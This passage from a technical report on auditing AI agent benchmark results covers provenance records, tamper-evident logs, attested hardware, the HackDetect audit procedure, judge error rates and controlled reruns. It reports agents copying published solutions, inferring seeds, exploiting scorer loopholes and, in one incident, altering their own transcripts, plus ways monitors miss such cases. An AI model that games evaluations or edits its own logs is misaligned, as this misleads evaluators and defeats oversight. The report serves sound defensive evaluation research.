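| 6. Work on the repair, steps 22 to 60 | Activity | Used 2 and 5; associated with the AI agent |
| 7. Patch | Entity | Generated by 6 |
| 8. Test run | Activity | Used 7 and the hidden tests; associated with the scorer |
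| 9. Pass | Entity | Generated by 8 |

An investigator following the links back from the pass reaches the engineer's remark in six links. Without entry 3, the same path would lead only to the instruction and the workspace, and the agent would seem to have found the function by itself.

The record should also distinguish her remark from any permission she gave. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking who gave whom authority separately from where information came from. Permission to run a script would go under authority, and the remark about the clocks under information.

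### The fields an investigator needs

The table lists what an evaluator should keep for each run. The last column assumes that the field is complete and accurate.

| Field | What it can confirm | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text of every model call | The prompt contained the answer | Prompt leakage |
| Model and harness versions, with settings | That version of the harness came with a stored solution | A change of model or harness as the reason why two scores differ |
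| Environment image and a hash of every file | A leftover repair or the hidden tests were in the workspace | Leftover files, if the hashes match a clean copy |
| Network and file access | The agent opened the published fix | Looking up the answer during the run |
| Memory before and after the run | Notes from an earlier run gave the answer | Help from saved notes |
| Human messages and actions, with times | A hint came just before the agent changed direction | A hint as the cause of anything that happened before it |
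| All attempts, including discarded ones | The reported run was the best of several | Selection of a lucky run |
| Submitted artefact | The patch is identical to a known solution | Repairs by a person before scoring, if the scored file is the same one |
| Scorer version and full output | The scorer accepted work that was wrong | A change of scorer as the reason why two scores differ |

Memorisation from training is missing from the table because no field in a run's record can exclude it.

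Published benchmarks often fall short of this list. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, a pilot audit from 2026, scored twelve papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed about their evaluations. The average was 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on older kinds of benchmark. None of the twelve fully specified its harness, mainly because they identified environment images by a tag, a label such as "latest" that the maintainers can later move to a different image. An identifier computed from the image's contents would always refer to the same image. The audit was small and needs repeating with more than one scorer.

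How much an evaluator has to keep depends on the claim. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give an exact test. Evidence is sufficient for a claim if any two runs that leave the same evidence also agree on whether the claim is true. In symbols, for every pair of runs r₁ and r₂,

E(r₁) = E(r₂) implies c(r₁) = c(r₂),

where E(r) is the evidence that the evaluator kept from run r, and c(r) is whether the claim is true of it. The hotel patch and its score are sufficient for the claim that the scorer accepted the patch. They are insufficient for the claim that the agent found the bug unaided, because all five runs could leave the same patch and the same score.

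A transcript may also lack the information needed to check a claim. Zhu and Chang studied a simulated market in which AI agents sell hotel rooms, and chose twelve claims that a researcher might make about it. One was about how much a buyer gained from a purchase. If a room is worth $200 to the buyer, the price is $150 and the buyer's best alternative is worth $20, the gain is $30. The transcript contains the price but not the buyer's private values, so nobody can recompute the gain from it.

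Zhu and Chang's full record was sufficient for all twelve claims, whereas transcripts and outcomes together were sufficient for none. But they designed the record for those claims, so a different evaluation would need its own list of fields.

### Detecting later changes

Evaluators can use a chain of hashes to detect changes to a finished record. The logging program computes a hash of the first entry. It then hashes each new entry together with the hash before it:

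h₁ = H(entry 1)

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose the hotel record has 60 entries, and someone later deletes the engineer's remark from entry 20. That changes h₂₀, which changes h₂₁, and so on up to h₆₀. Anyone who knows the original h₆₀ can recompute the chain and see that the record has changed.

This works only if the original hash is stored where the editor can't alter it. Someone who controls the only copy of the record could delete the remark and recompute all the later hashes. The logging program should send its latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals.

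The chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the engineer edits a file by hand and the harness logs the edit as the agent's work, every hash will still match. *AI Identity*, a 2026 review of standards for AI agents, describes a similar limit in that an audit trail records an agent's actions but can't show that the intent behind them was legitimate.

A chain can also fail to reveal a deleted run. In one trial, Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 planned runs before starting any of them, and each finished run added a signed receipt to a chain. When they removed the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain. Only a comparison with the signed list revealed the gap, and their checking program then reported that it could not confirm the results were complete.

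An operator who claims to have made one attempt at each task should therefore publish the list of attempts beforehand. The operator could still run the agent 20 times privately, then sign a list of only the tasks it usually passes. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that runs kept away from the logging system remain invisible. In their trial, one operator held all the signing keys, so a real evaluation would need an independent witness. The receipts added little overhead, taking about 10 kilobytes per run and adding 0.02% to the model's running time.

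### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An AI agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to change files there, including the log of its own run. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. The harness should therefore write the log to a separate machine that the agent can't access. The evaluator can also compare the log with records that someone else keeps, such as the model provider's list of calls.

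*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a 2026 paper on detecting invented tool calls, describes a related safeguard. The software that carries out the model's tool calls signs a receipt for each one, containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key. If the hotel agent reports running the library's full set of tests but no receipt exists, the investigator has good reason to disbelieve it. A receipt for a web search shows which page came back, but not whether the page was correct.

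### Checking which model ran

The model's name in the record may be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the log. An evaluator who tests a commercial model sends text to the provider's server and receives text and a model name back. If the provider has quietly replaced that model with a compressed version that costs less to run, the evaluator will record the wrong version.

*What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (Kim and Lee, ICML 2026) examines whether an outsider can tell if a service is running a descendant of a known model, such as a version with further training. It assumes that the outsider has only ordinary access to the model's interface and cannot control the prompts, and that the model contains no planted identifying marks.

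An outsider could often tell whether one model descended from another if the interface returned a log-probability for each token, which shows how likely that piece of text was under the model. Across 182 model variants in six families, a score based on these values separated descendants from other models of the same family with an AUC of 0.85 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The method didn't work without log-probabilities, although comparing the wording of responses could still help if the outsider knew the prompts.

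Even with log-probabilities, the method could not identify which descendant was running, and a provider could defeat it with a suitable system prompt. Kim and Lee recommend it for screening and not as proof. A provenance record needs the exact version, but a match would show only that the service runs some relative of the named model, which might be the original or the cheaper replacement.

### Running the evaluation on attested hardware

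Special hardware can provide stronger evidence of which model ran. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs inside. In a process called remote attestation, the chip measures the software as it loads and signs a report of the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer, then compares the measurement with the one expected for the approved software.

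Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used it to run benchmarks:

1. The auditor and the model's developer each check that the environment is running the approved software.
2. The auditor sends in the test program and questions in encrypted form, and the developer sends in the encrypted model.
3. The environment runs the test and produces a score.
4. It signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, then publishes the statement in a public log.

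Neither side sees the other's material, and readers can check that the score belongs to that model and that version of the test.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran on CPUs because the hardware Schnabl and colleagues chose did not support GPUs, which usually run language models. They used a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| | Attested prototype | Same processors, no attestation | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
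|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

An agent would need about 15 hours to write 100,000 tokens at the prototype's speed, compared with about 8 minutes on the graphics processor. Most of that difference comes from the choice of processor, since attestation had little effect on speed, though it roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics processors to have an overhead as low as fivefold.

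Newer hardware has removed one of the limits they described, that attestation did not work across several graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in August 2026, describes systems that encrypt the links between processors and let an outsider verify the whole arrangement. This makes attested tests of large models more practical, because those models need many processors.

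*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, a November 2026 paper, connects attestation to logging. Its software checks the downloaded model against expected hashes before loading it, and passes on data only after confirming that it is connected to the expected log. An evaluator with this set-up could record the exact model version instead of relying on the provider's label.

Attestation still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey, adds that attackers can sometimes extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing, and concludes that the technology needs more research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

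An attested score can also be misleading for the same reasons as an ordinary score. If the hotel instruction names the faulty line, the hardware will still certify that the agent passed the test with that instruction. Agents may also read web pages or receive messages from people outside the protected environment, and the evaluator would have to log those separately.

### Shared formats for the record

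Investigators can compare runs from different organisations more easily if the records share a format. According to Taufer and colleagues, OpenTelemetry GenAI and OpenInference standardise how software logs its calls to a model. Evaluation frameworks such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect have their own logs. *AI Identity* found that no single standard for audit trails between organisations had yet been widely adopted.

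An audit doesn't have to wait for a shared format. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, published in October 2026, checks results using the transcripts, outputs and grading programs that benchmarks already save. Even a shared format can't recover information that nobody recorded. For example, an OpenTelemetry log of the hotel run might describe every model call perfectly but omit the four earlier attempts that the engineer threw away.

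### Whether to publish the record

Ganhotra argues for the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and would apply it to companies' internal benchmarks too. His audit trail describes the benchmark more than the individual runs. It includes the results of manual reviews, the tests' unstated requirements, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any subset of tasks with fewer faults.

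Companies could publish much of this at little risk, but they often withhold it. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken but did not publish which ones, so other developers can't recalculate their scores on the rest.

Transcripts are harder to publish safely. They may contain the test questions and answers, which later models could train on or later agents could find, as Pang and colleagues saw. Transcripts can also contain a customer's private data, or reasoning that the model's developer regards as a trade secret.

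Publishing only hashes of the sensitive parts avoids some of these problems, but a short answer can be guessed from its hash. If an evaluator publishes the hash of 12, anyone can hash 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matches. Zhu and Chang therefore combine each secret with a long random number before hashing it, and give the number only to the auditor.

In their trial, a reader could confirm from the public part of the record that all 30 runs were present and had followed the same protocol. The evidence for the eight claims about what happened in the individual sales was private, so a reader couldn't verify any of them without the auditor's key.

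### Access for third parties

An outside auditor can read the full record under agreed conditions and publish the conclusions, even when the record contains a company's most sensitive material. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning.

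METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where marked in the text.

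Readers have to trust that statement, and METR was open about the pressures it faced. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR also depended on OpenAI to select the data. OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

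According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked that investigators also be able to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data with AI classifiers. Such a search could show, for example, how often similar incidents occurred during training. A search for benchmark questions could supply the evidence of memorisation that a run's record lacks.

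An auditor who holds such material has to protect it. METR (2026) sorts the company data it handles into four levels of sensitivity, with published transcripts at the lowest, and uses information barriers to restrict which staff can see the rest. Some owners won't let their data leave their systems, and *Open Security Benchmark*, a 2026 framework for testing agents that defend company networks, lets a company run both the test and the AI judges on its own systems. Attested hardware could make the results of such private tests more credible. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 study, finds that such hardware can hide the model from a regulator and the tests from whoever operates the hardware.

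How much an evaluator should publish depends on what is still secret. The hotel bug and its repair have been public since April 2024, so publishing the instruction, the list of attempts and the engineer's messages would reveal little that a later agent couldn't already find. The evaluator could give the hidden tests and the model's private reasoning to an auditor. If the benchmark's questions are unpublished, the evaluator should give the auditor the transcripts too, and could publish only the benchmark's audit results, the versions of the model, harness and scorer, the number of attempts, and a hash of the full record.

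## Tracing a result to its source from the record

The full record of the hotel run might be hundreds of pages long, and only one line contains the engineer's hint. An auditor has to find that line and then show that it affected the score. HackDetect, which Shao and colleagues published in July 2026, sets out a procedure for this. A language model does most of the reading, but a person could follow the same steps.

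### HackDetect step by step

1. Reconstruct the rules. The benchmark's specification should establish what the task asks for, what the agent may use, what should stay hidden and how the scorer awards points.
2. Select candidate evidence. A filter picks out anything that might matter, such as a file the agent opened, some lines of the submission or an unusual score. It deliberately picks too much and attaches no verdict.
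3. Judge each candidate. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, receives one candidate at a time together with the rules and the score. It can open the run's saved files, but it can't run commands, use the network or rescore the work. It decides what the benchmark left within reach, whether the agent used it, and whether the affected work earned credit.
4. Check every citation. The judge has to cite an exact event, file or line for each answer. HackDetect rejects citations to items that don't exist and compares the rest with the transcript, the submission and the scorer's output.
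5. Leave unsupported links open. A score counts as misleading only if the evidence supports exposure, use and credit. Otherwise the judge notes which link is missing.

Showing the judge one candidate at a time takes little compute and keeps a decisive line from getting lost in several megabytes of text. But the judge may never see evidence that the filter missed.

The judge rates its confidence that the exposure occurred separately from its confidence that the exposure affected the score. For example, it can report high confidence that an agent was able to read the hidden tests but low confidence that they influenced the patch.

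Shao and colleagues label a run "partial" if the evidence is incomplete, but also if the agent inflated only some parts of the score. They count every run not labelled "no" as a measurement failure, so their total could include runs with incomplete evidence.

### The sorting network

The sorting-network run in *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the first step. The task is to design a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The agent starts from a design with 80 comparisons, and the reference solution has 60.

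Shao and colleagues treat searching for a small sorting network as the capability the task was meant to test, and their judge found all three links. The evidence for exposure was that the task pointed to a known network. Such networks are publicly listed for up to 32 inputs on the web page *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*. The evidence for use was that the agent copied the layout and did no search, and the evidence for credit was that it received full marks.

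The scorer's output shows directly that the agent received credit, but the auditor has to infer that it used the source. A count of 60 would not be enough evidence, because a good search could also reach it. The matching layout is better evidence, and so is the absence of a search from the tool calls, since finding such a network normally requires running a program.

The weakest part is the interpretation of the rules. Xu and colleagues say the standard construction can be beaten by reproducing the best layouts from the literature or by running a careful search. The agent reproduced a known layout, so its score arguably reflects the task as they described it. Shao and colleagues could object that AutoLab is meant to test hours of repeated improvement, which copying a layout doesn't require. But the scoring favours copying, because an agent that found a network with fewer than 60 comparisons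 would earn nothing extra. Such a network may exist, since mathematicians have proved only that 16 inputs need at least 55.

Other cases need less inference. The identifier of one SWE-bench Pro task, from the online book catalogue Open Library, contained the hash of the public commit that fixed the problem. The log shows that the agent downloaded the project, found that commit and copied its files into the submission.

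### Accuracy and audit results

To test HackDetect, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science transcripts by hand. In 38, the agent had copied the solution from the source paper, and HackDetect flagged 29 of these. It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had derived the answer itself, and none of the 3 in which the model had recalled it. So the agent had copied the solution in 94% of the runs HackDetect flagged, but HackDetect missed about a quarter of the runs with copying. On another 21 transcripts, from MLS-Bench, its results matched the human labels every time.

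They then audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The percentages look comparable, but they cover different things.

| Benchmarks | Transcripts | Positive | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | Passing runs only |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | Tasks with a shortcut within reach, used or not |
| SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual; Terminal-Bench; WildClawBench | 478 | 5.7% to 21.7% | Runs preselected as suspicious |
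| FrontierSWE, NL2Repo-Bench, DeepSWE, Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 557 | 1.0% to 9.5% | Runs not preselected as suspicious |
| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal test suites | 820 | None | Runs not preselected as suspicious |

The Frontier Science agents made 960 attempts, and the 331 positive runs are 34% of those attempts and 67% of the passes. The 67% is therefore the share of passes that were misleading. AutoLab's 66.7% is the share of tasks that were faulty, since it includes the hash-join task, where the agent ignored the exposed values and wrote a genuine solution.

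The preselected samples can't show how common a problem is. Suppose the 106 transcripts from SWE-bench Verified were the most suspicious of 500, and the other 394 were clean. The 23 positives would then be 21.7% of the sample but only 4.6% of all runs.

The clean results also call for some caution, because the four internal suites apparently belong to Tencent, where several of the researchers work. It would help if an outside team repeated the audit of those suites.

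### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Missed cases lower a reported rate and false alarms raise it. If the auditor knows how often the judge makes each mistake, a standard formula corrects for both:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For Frontier Science, the detection rate is 29/38 = 0.763 and the false-alarm rate is 2/12 = 0.167. The corrected rate is

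(0.670 − 0.167) / (0.763 − 0.167) = 0.84.

The correction raises the rate from 67% to 84% because copying is so common that the copied solutions the judge misses outnumber the genuine ones it wrongly flags.

Any report of the 84% should include its uncertainty. Twelve clean cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the 95% interval for 2 out of 12 runs from about 2% to 48%. If only the false-alarm rate changed, those two values would put the corrected rate at 87% or 67%. The detection rate is also uncertain, with an interval from about 60% to 89%. At 60%, the formula gives an impossible true rate of more than 100%.

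The hand labels also give a direct estimate of the share of copied solutions that doesn't depend on the judge. If the 53 transcripts were a random sample of the passes, the estimate is 38/53, or 72%, with an interval of roughly 58% to 83%.

False alarms distort the measured copying rate far more when copying is rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 runs copied a solution. A judge with the same error rates would correctly flag about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 163 of the other 980, so it would report a copying rate of 18% when the true rate was 2%.

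HackDetect's 17% false-alarm rate doesn't hold on every benchmark. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 137 of the 820 transcripts in the bottom row of the table, but it flagged none. Error rates from one benchmark therefore don't carry over to another, and an auditor needs a hand-labelled sample from each one, including plenty of clean runs.

An audit that finds nothing also needs enough transcripts to mean something. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many an auditor must read, without finding a violation, to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs contain one. The number n has to satisfy

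(1 − 0.05 × detection rate)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

A person who catches 80% of violations needs about 75 transcripts, while a model that catches half needs about 120. The 300 clean transcripts from one internal suite are more than enough, but the 60 from another are too few.

### What a reader of transcripts will miss

When an agent recalls an answer, the record contains no search, download or opened file for the filter to select. HackDetect treats recall inconsistently. It puts the three recalled Frontier Science answers outside the audit's scope but counts the sorting network, which the agent had apparently also recalled.

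A program can also exploit a regularity in the way a benchmark generates its tasks. Shao and colleagues built an example from an MLS-Bench task in which the agent must work out from a table of data which variables influence which others. The program that generated the data always placed causes in earlier columns than their effects. A solution that allowed only earlier columns to influence later ones raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, though it had learned nothing about causes from the data. The code looks like a reasonable modelling choice, and the agent opened no forbidden file. To see the problem, an auditor would have to read the generator as well as the transcript, or shuffle the columns and rerun the submitted program.

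In another constructed example, an agent chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The "random" payoffs came from a seed, a starting number that determines all the later ones. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced what it had seen in the first round, then picked the best option every time. These examples don't show how often agents do this, but EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, reports a real case in which the scorer reused a seed and the agent inferred it and tuned its solution to it.

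In the audits with complete coverage, public answers accounted for 303 of 352 misleading scores and generator regularities for 7. Shao and colleagues conclude that the most common shortcuts are the easiest to detect. That may be true, but detectors miss more of the shortcuts that are hard to detect, so the audits would probably show this pattern even if generator regularities were common.

The agent's stated reasoning is another weak source of evidence, because it may not report what drove the answer. When Mohl and colleagues planted correct solutions in the prompt, the transcripts rarely revealed them. A model that reviews transcripts can also be misled by what the agent wrote. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined 34 transcripts for each detector model it tested. Some detectors judged a run harmless because the agent had sounded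 aware of what it was doing. When they correctly identified a problem, they had usually quoted the code itself.

Stated reasoning is most useful when it leads to an action the auditor can check. In a SWE-bench Verified run on Django, Claude Sonnet 4.6 remarked that a later change to the project already contained the fix. The log records that it opened that change, and its patch matched the fix, including the explanatory comment. The logged action and the matching patch would be equally strong evidence without the remark.

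### Keyword rules, model judges and people

Keyword rules take little enough compute to run on every transcript, and they give the same result each time. But they find only the patterns their writer thought of, and they match text without regard to context. In the Ansible run where the agent copied the maintainers' patch, a rule also flagged a separate action that was part of the agent's own harmless test script, and the model judge dismissed that flag.

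*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, uses rules to select suspicious runs and a model judge to throw out the false alarms. The judge's instructions state that most flagged runs are false positives. This protects legitimate runs, but it may also make the judge more likely to dismiss real cases.

Model judges do well when the question is narrow. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that on unambiguous programming-contest problems, GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known case. But many judges failed on a problem with a faulty test, and according to the paper, large codebases would probably be harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with the majority view of three people on 200 cases. The judges agreed well with the majority about which files an agent had read, but less well about whether it had followed its instructions, which required keeping track of a whole log.

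In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents followed policies, the judge flagged far too many cases, 77% compared with the 20% that people flagged. The table compares this judge's error rates with those of other judges, using the human labels as the standard.

| Judge | What it looked for | Real cases found | Clean cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackDetect on Frontier Science | Copied solutions | 76% | 17% |
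| Mohl and colleagues' scanner, GPT-5.4 | Access to answers | 70% | 16% |
| Mohl and colleagues' scanner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Access to answers | 42% | 5% |
| *PROBE*'s judge | Policy violations | 90% | 73% |

The two scanners had identical instructions and read the same transcripts, so an evaluator who switched from one model to the other could report a different rate of leakage even though the agents' behavior had not changed.

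Two model judges can also agree and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the same runs, and they agreed on 93.6% of them. It then collected human labels, mostly for difficult cases. The two models had agreed on 23 of the human-labelled cases, but their shared verdict matched the human label in only 18. These cases were unusually hard, so the result doesn't estimate the models' usual accuracy, but it shows that a second model can't replace a person on the runs most likely to be disputed.

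Human reviewers are a better standard when the question is clear. The human annotators in *PROBE* disagreed on only one of 208 cases. Mohl and colleagues asked a vaguer question, whether a flaw undermined the benchmark, and their graders often reasonably disagreed. Those graders also saw the scanners' verdicts before giving their own on the final test set, which may have made the scanners look more accurate. The main limit on human review is length, since some evaluations produce 100 million tokens or more per task, too many for anyone to read.

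It is probably best to let rules and a model judge narrow the search, then have a person check every flag that would change a published score. The person should also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, because otherwise the auditor can't estimate how many cases the judge missed. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark and weighted the results to represent the whole set.

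### From a surprising score to a verdict

An auditor who starts from a surprising score can work through these questions in order:

1. Did the submission really do the task? If it is empty or wrong, the scorer is at fault, and there is no success to trace.
2. What does the benchmark claim to measure, and what may the agent use? The auditor should write this down before reading the transcript and quote the rule, since the sorting-network verdict turned on it.
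3. Which parts of the record are missing? If nobody kept the full prompt, for example, the auditor can't rule out prompt leakage.
4. What could have supplied the answer? The list should cover the prompt, the files, the web, saved memory, people, the task generator and the training data.
5. Did the agent encounter that source before it had the answer?
6. Does the submission show the source's influence, such as an odd comment or an unusual layout that appears in both?
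7. Did the scorer give credit for the affected part?
8. Can a second person reach the same answers from the cited lines alone?

An attribution is supported if the evidence for exposure, use and credit still holds after the last question. Only a rerun can show whether the agent would have failed without the source. The auditor can reject a source if the record shows that it was absent, came too late or had no influence on the credited work. If the record supports neither conclusion, the attribution stays undecided.

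In the hotel task, the record would support the engineer's hint as an explanation for the result and rule out a leftover repair, which the agent opened too late for it to matter. Even a complete record would not settle whether the result came from memory.

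## Measuring each source's share by controlled reruns

The record of the hotel run shows that the agent opened the right function one step after the engineer mentioned the clocks, but it can't show what the agent would have done if she had said nothing. The agent might have given up on the invoice template at step 25 and found the bug by itself.

Comparing other runs that had a hint with runs that didn't would not settle the matter, because engineers are more likely to step in when an agent is struggling. Hinted runs could then have the lower pass rate even if every hint helped. A controlled rerun avoids this problem. The evaluator repeats the same task with the same model, harness and scorer, and changes only the suspected source. The result is a score gap:

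score gap = score with the shortcut − score without it

Suppose the agent passes the hotel task in 90% of runs with the hint and 60% without it. If the hint never causes a run to fail, the 30-point gap means that about a third of the passes with the hint depended on it. The gap alone isn't enough to identify which passes those were.

A gap can also be negative. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents repair several bugs in one repository. The paper reports pass rates of 58.9% per bug when each repair started from a correct repository and 36.5% when the agent inherited its own earlier work. Leftover files helped the agent in the hotel task, but here they lowered the pass rate by 22.4 points.

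### Five gaps and their comparisons

Shao and colleagues call this quantity the "Mislead gap" and report it for five cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | Gap | What served as the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 | The same submission, rescored after a validity check |
| An agent exploited a loophole in EdgeBench's evaluation software | 0.859 | A paired score from EdgeBench's developers |
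| An agent inferred hidden targets from EdgeBench's feedback | 0.835 | A paired score from EdgeBench's developers |
| A program used the order of the columns in an MLS-Bench causal task | 0.621 | A version without the revealing order |
| Agents used the source papers in Frontier Science | 0.447 | Runs on the same tasks that did not use the source |

Some of these comparisons are much better than others. Rescoring the empty submission is the cleanest because only the scorer changed. In the MLS-Bench case, which the researchers constructed, the gap is the program's score of 0.639 minus a comparison score of 0.018. They describe the 0.018 in one place as the score on a version of the data without the revealing order, and in another as the score one turn earlier, before the program used the order. If it is the earlier score, the program changed as well as the shortcut.

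The Frontier Science figure needs the most caution. It is the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and the rest, which averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues present this 0.447 gap as the effect of removing access to the answer. However, an agent that derives the right answer by itself will also tend to match the paper, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between right and wrong answers, whatever their origin.

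Shao and colleagues could calculate a gap only where they had a comparison, so the range from 0.447 to 1.00 is not an estimate of how much shortcuts usually inflate scores. They don't extrapolate from these cases to whole benchmarks. When Pang and colleagues blocked leaked answers on BrowseComp, overall scores fell by far less.

### Planting a wrong answer

Removing a source can have effects beyond removing the answer it contains. If the evaluator blocks a web page, the agent also loses everything else on that page and may search differently afterwards. Adding a source can have side effects too, because even a new sentence with no useful information can draw the agent's attention to the right passage.

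AcquaBench, which Luo and Peng published in July 2026, deals with this by giving an agent three versions of each question:

- In the clean version, the agent can consult only the passages that the benchmark supplies.
- In the correct-answer version, one of those passages also contains a short sentence that states the answer.
- In the wrong-answer version, the same passage contains the same sentence, but with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

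One question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In the clean version, a Llama model wrongly named Resnais and two other people. It answered correctly when given a sentence naming Alain Robbe-Grillet. When the sentence named Oldham County, the model answered "Oldham County", which shows it was copying.

Researchers need the wrong-answer version because a model can go from failing to passing for reasons unrelated to the planted answer. In a check that used only the search channel, the Llama model failed 80 questions in the clean version. It passed 35 of them when the correct answer was present, but it also passed 11 with a wrong answer in its place. Without the wrong-answer version, a researcher might attribute all 35 passes to the leak, when some would probably have changed after any edit to the text.

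Luo and Peng sampled 150 questions from HotpotQA, a test based on Wikipedia passages, and could write a suitable sentence for 135. In each run, the agent received its evidence through one of four channels: a search, a lookup tool, a stored memory or a message from another agent. All four draw on the same passages and return the same five results for a given query, so they differ only in name and format. Each model answered all 135 questions through each channel, making 540 runs per version. Luo and Peng's intervals account for the dependence between the four runs on each question.

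| Model | Clean | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Correct minus clean | Correct minus wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points (19.6 to 32.4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points (18.0 to 30.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points (13.5 to 24.8) |

The last column is good evidence that the models followed the planted value, because only that value differs between the two versions. But it overstates how much a leaked answer would inflate a score, because it adds the gain from a correct answer to the loss from a wrong one. For Llama, the correct answer raised the score by about 18 points and the wrong answer lowered it by about 8. To measure the inflation, an evaluator should use "correct minus clean", and use the wrong answer to check that the agent was following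 the value.

### An answer split across two passages

Luo and Peng also tested whether a simple detector could find the copied answers. For each passage the agent read, the detector multiplies two shares:

passage score = share of the question's words in the passage × share of the agent's answer's words in the passage

The run gets the score of its highest-scoring passage. A passage containing 80% of the question's words and the whole answer would score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The planted sentence in the Resnais example restated the question and gave the answer, so it scored 1.

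The detector worked well when one passage contained the whole answer. It separated runs in which the planted answer had turned a failure into a pass from runs that passed in the clean version, with an AUC between 0.925 and 0.968 for the three models, where 0.5 is chance.

For a separate set of 36 questions, Luo and Peng then split the evidence for each answer across two passages. One question asked who a certain film was dedicated to. The agent read in one passage that the film was dedicated to a meaningless code and in another that the code stood for Sam Phillips, and it gave the right name. The run's score was only 0.118 because the passage with the name had few words in common with the question, and the passage about the film didn't contain the name.

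On these questions the detector's AUC fell to 0.376 for Llama and 0.142 for the larger Qwen model. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked copied answers below clean passes. Reversing the ranking wouldn't fix this, because the detector would then miss answers copied from a single passage.

The reruns still showed an effect, because comparing scores does not require the evaluator to know which passage contained the answer. Llama scored 11.8 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, and Qwen scored 14.6 points higher. But the Qwen result is weaker than it looks, because most of the gap came from the wrong answer lowering its score. Qwen scored only 4.2 points higher with the correct answer than in the clean version, with an interval from −4.9 to 13.2. The detector results are also based on few copied answers, 25 for Llama and 12 for Qwen.

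A real leak could be split the same way. One web page might name the function that counts hotel nights, while another explains that clock changes break calculations based on hours. Neither page contains the whole fix, so an auditor who judges each page separately could miss the leak.

### How the five-point lead vanished

In the clean version, the larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points (interval 0.2 to 10.2). That lead disappeared when the correct answer was available, because the planted answers raised the larger model's score by only 11.3 points and the smaller model's by 16.9.

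One reason is that the larger model had less room to improve, since it failed 151 of the 540 clean runs and the smaller one failed 178. A leaked answer can't add a point to a task the model already passes. Leaks can therefore hide a real difference between two models even if both copy whenever they can. In the wrong-answer version, the larger model still led by 4.3 points, although the interval for that lead barely includes zero.

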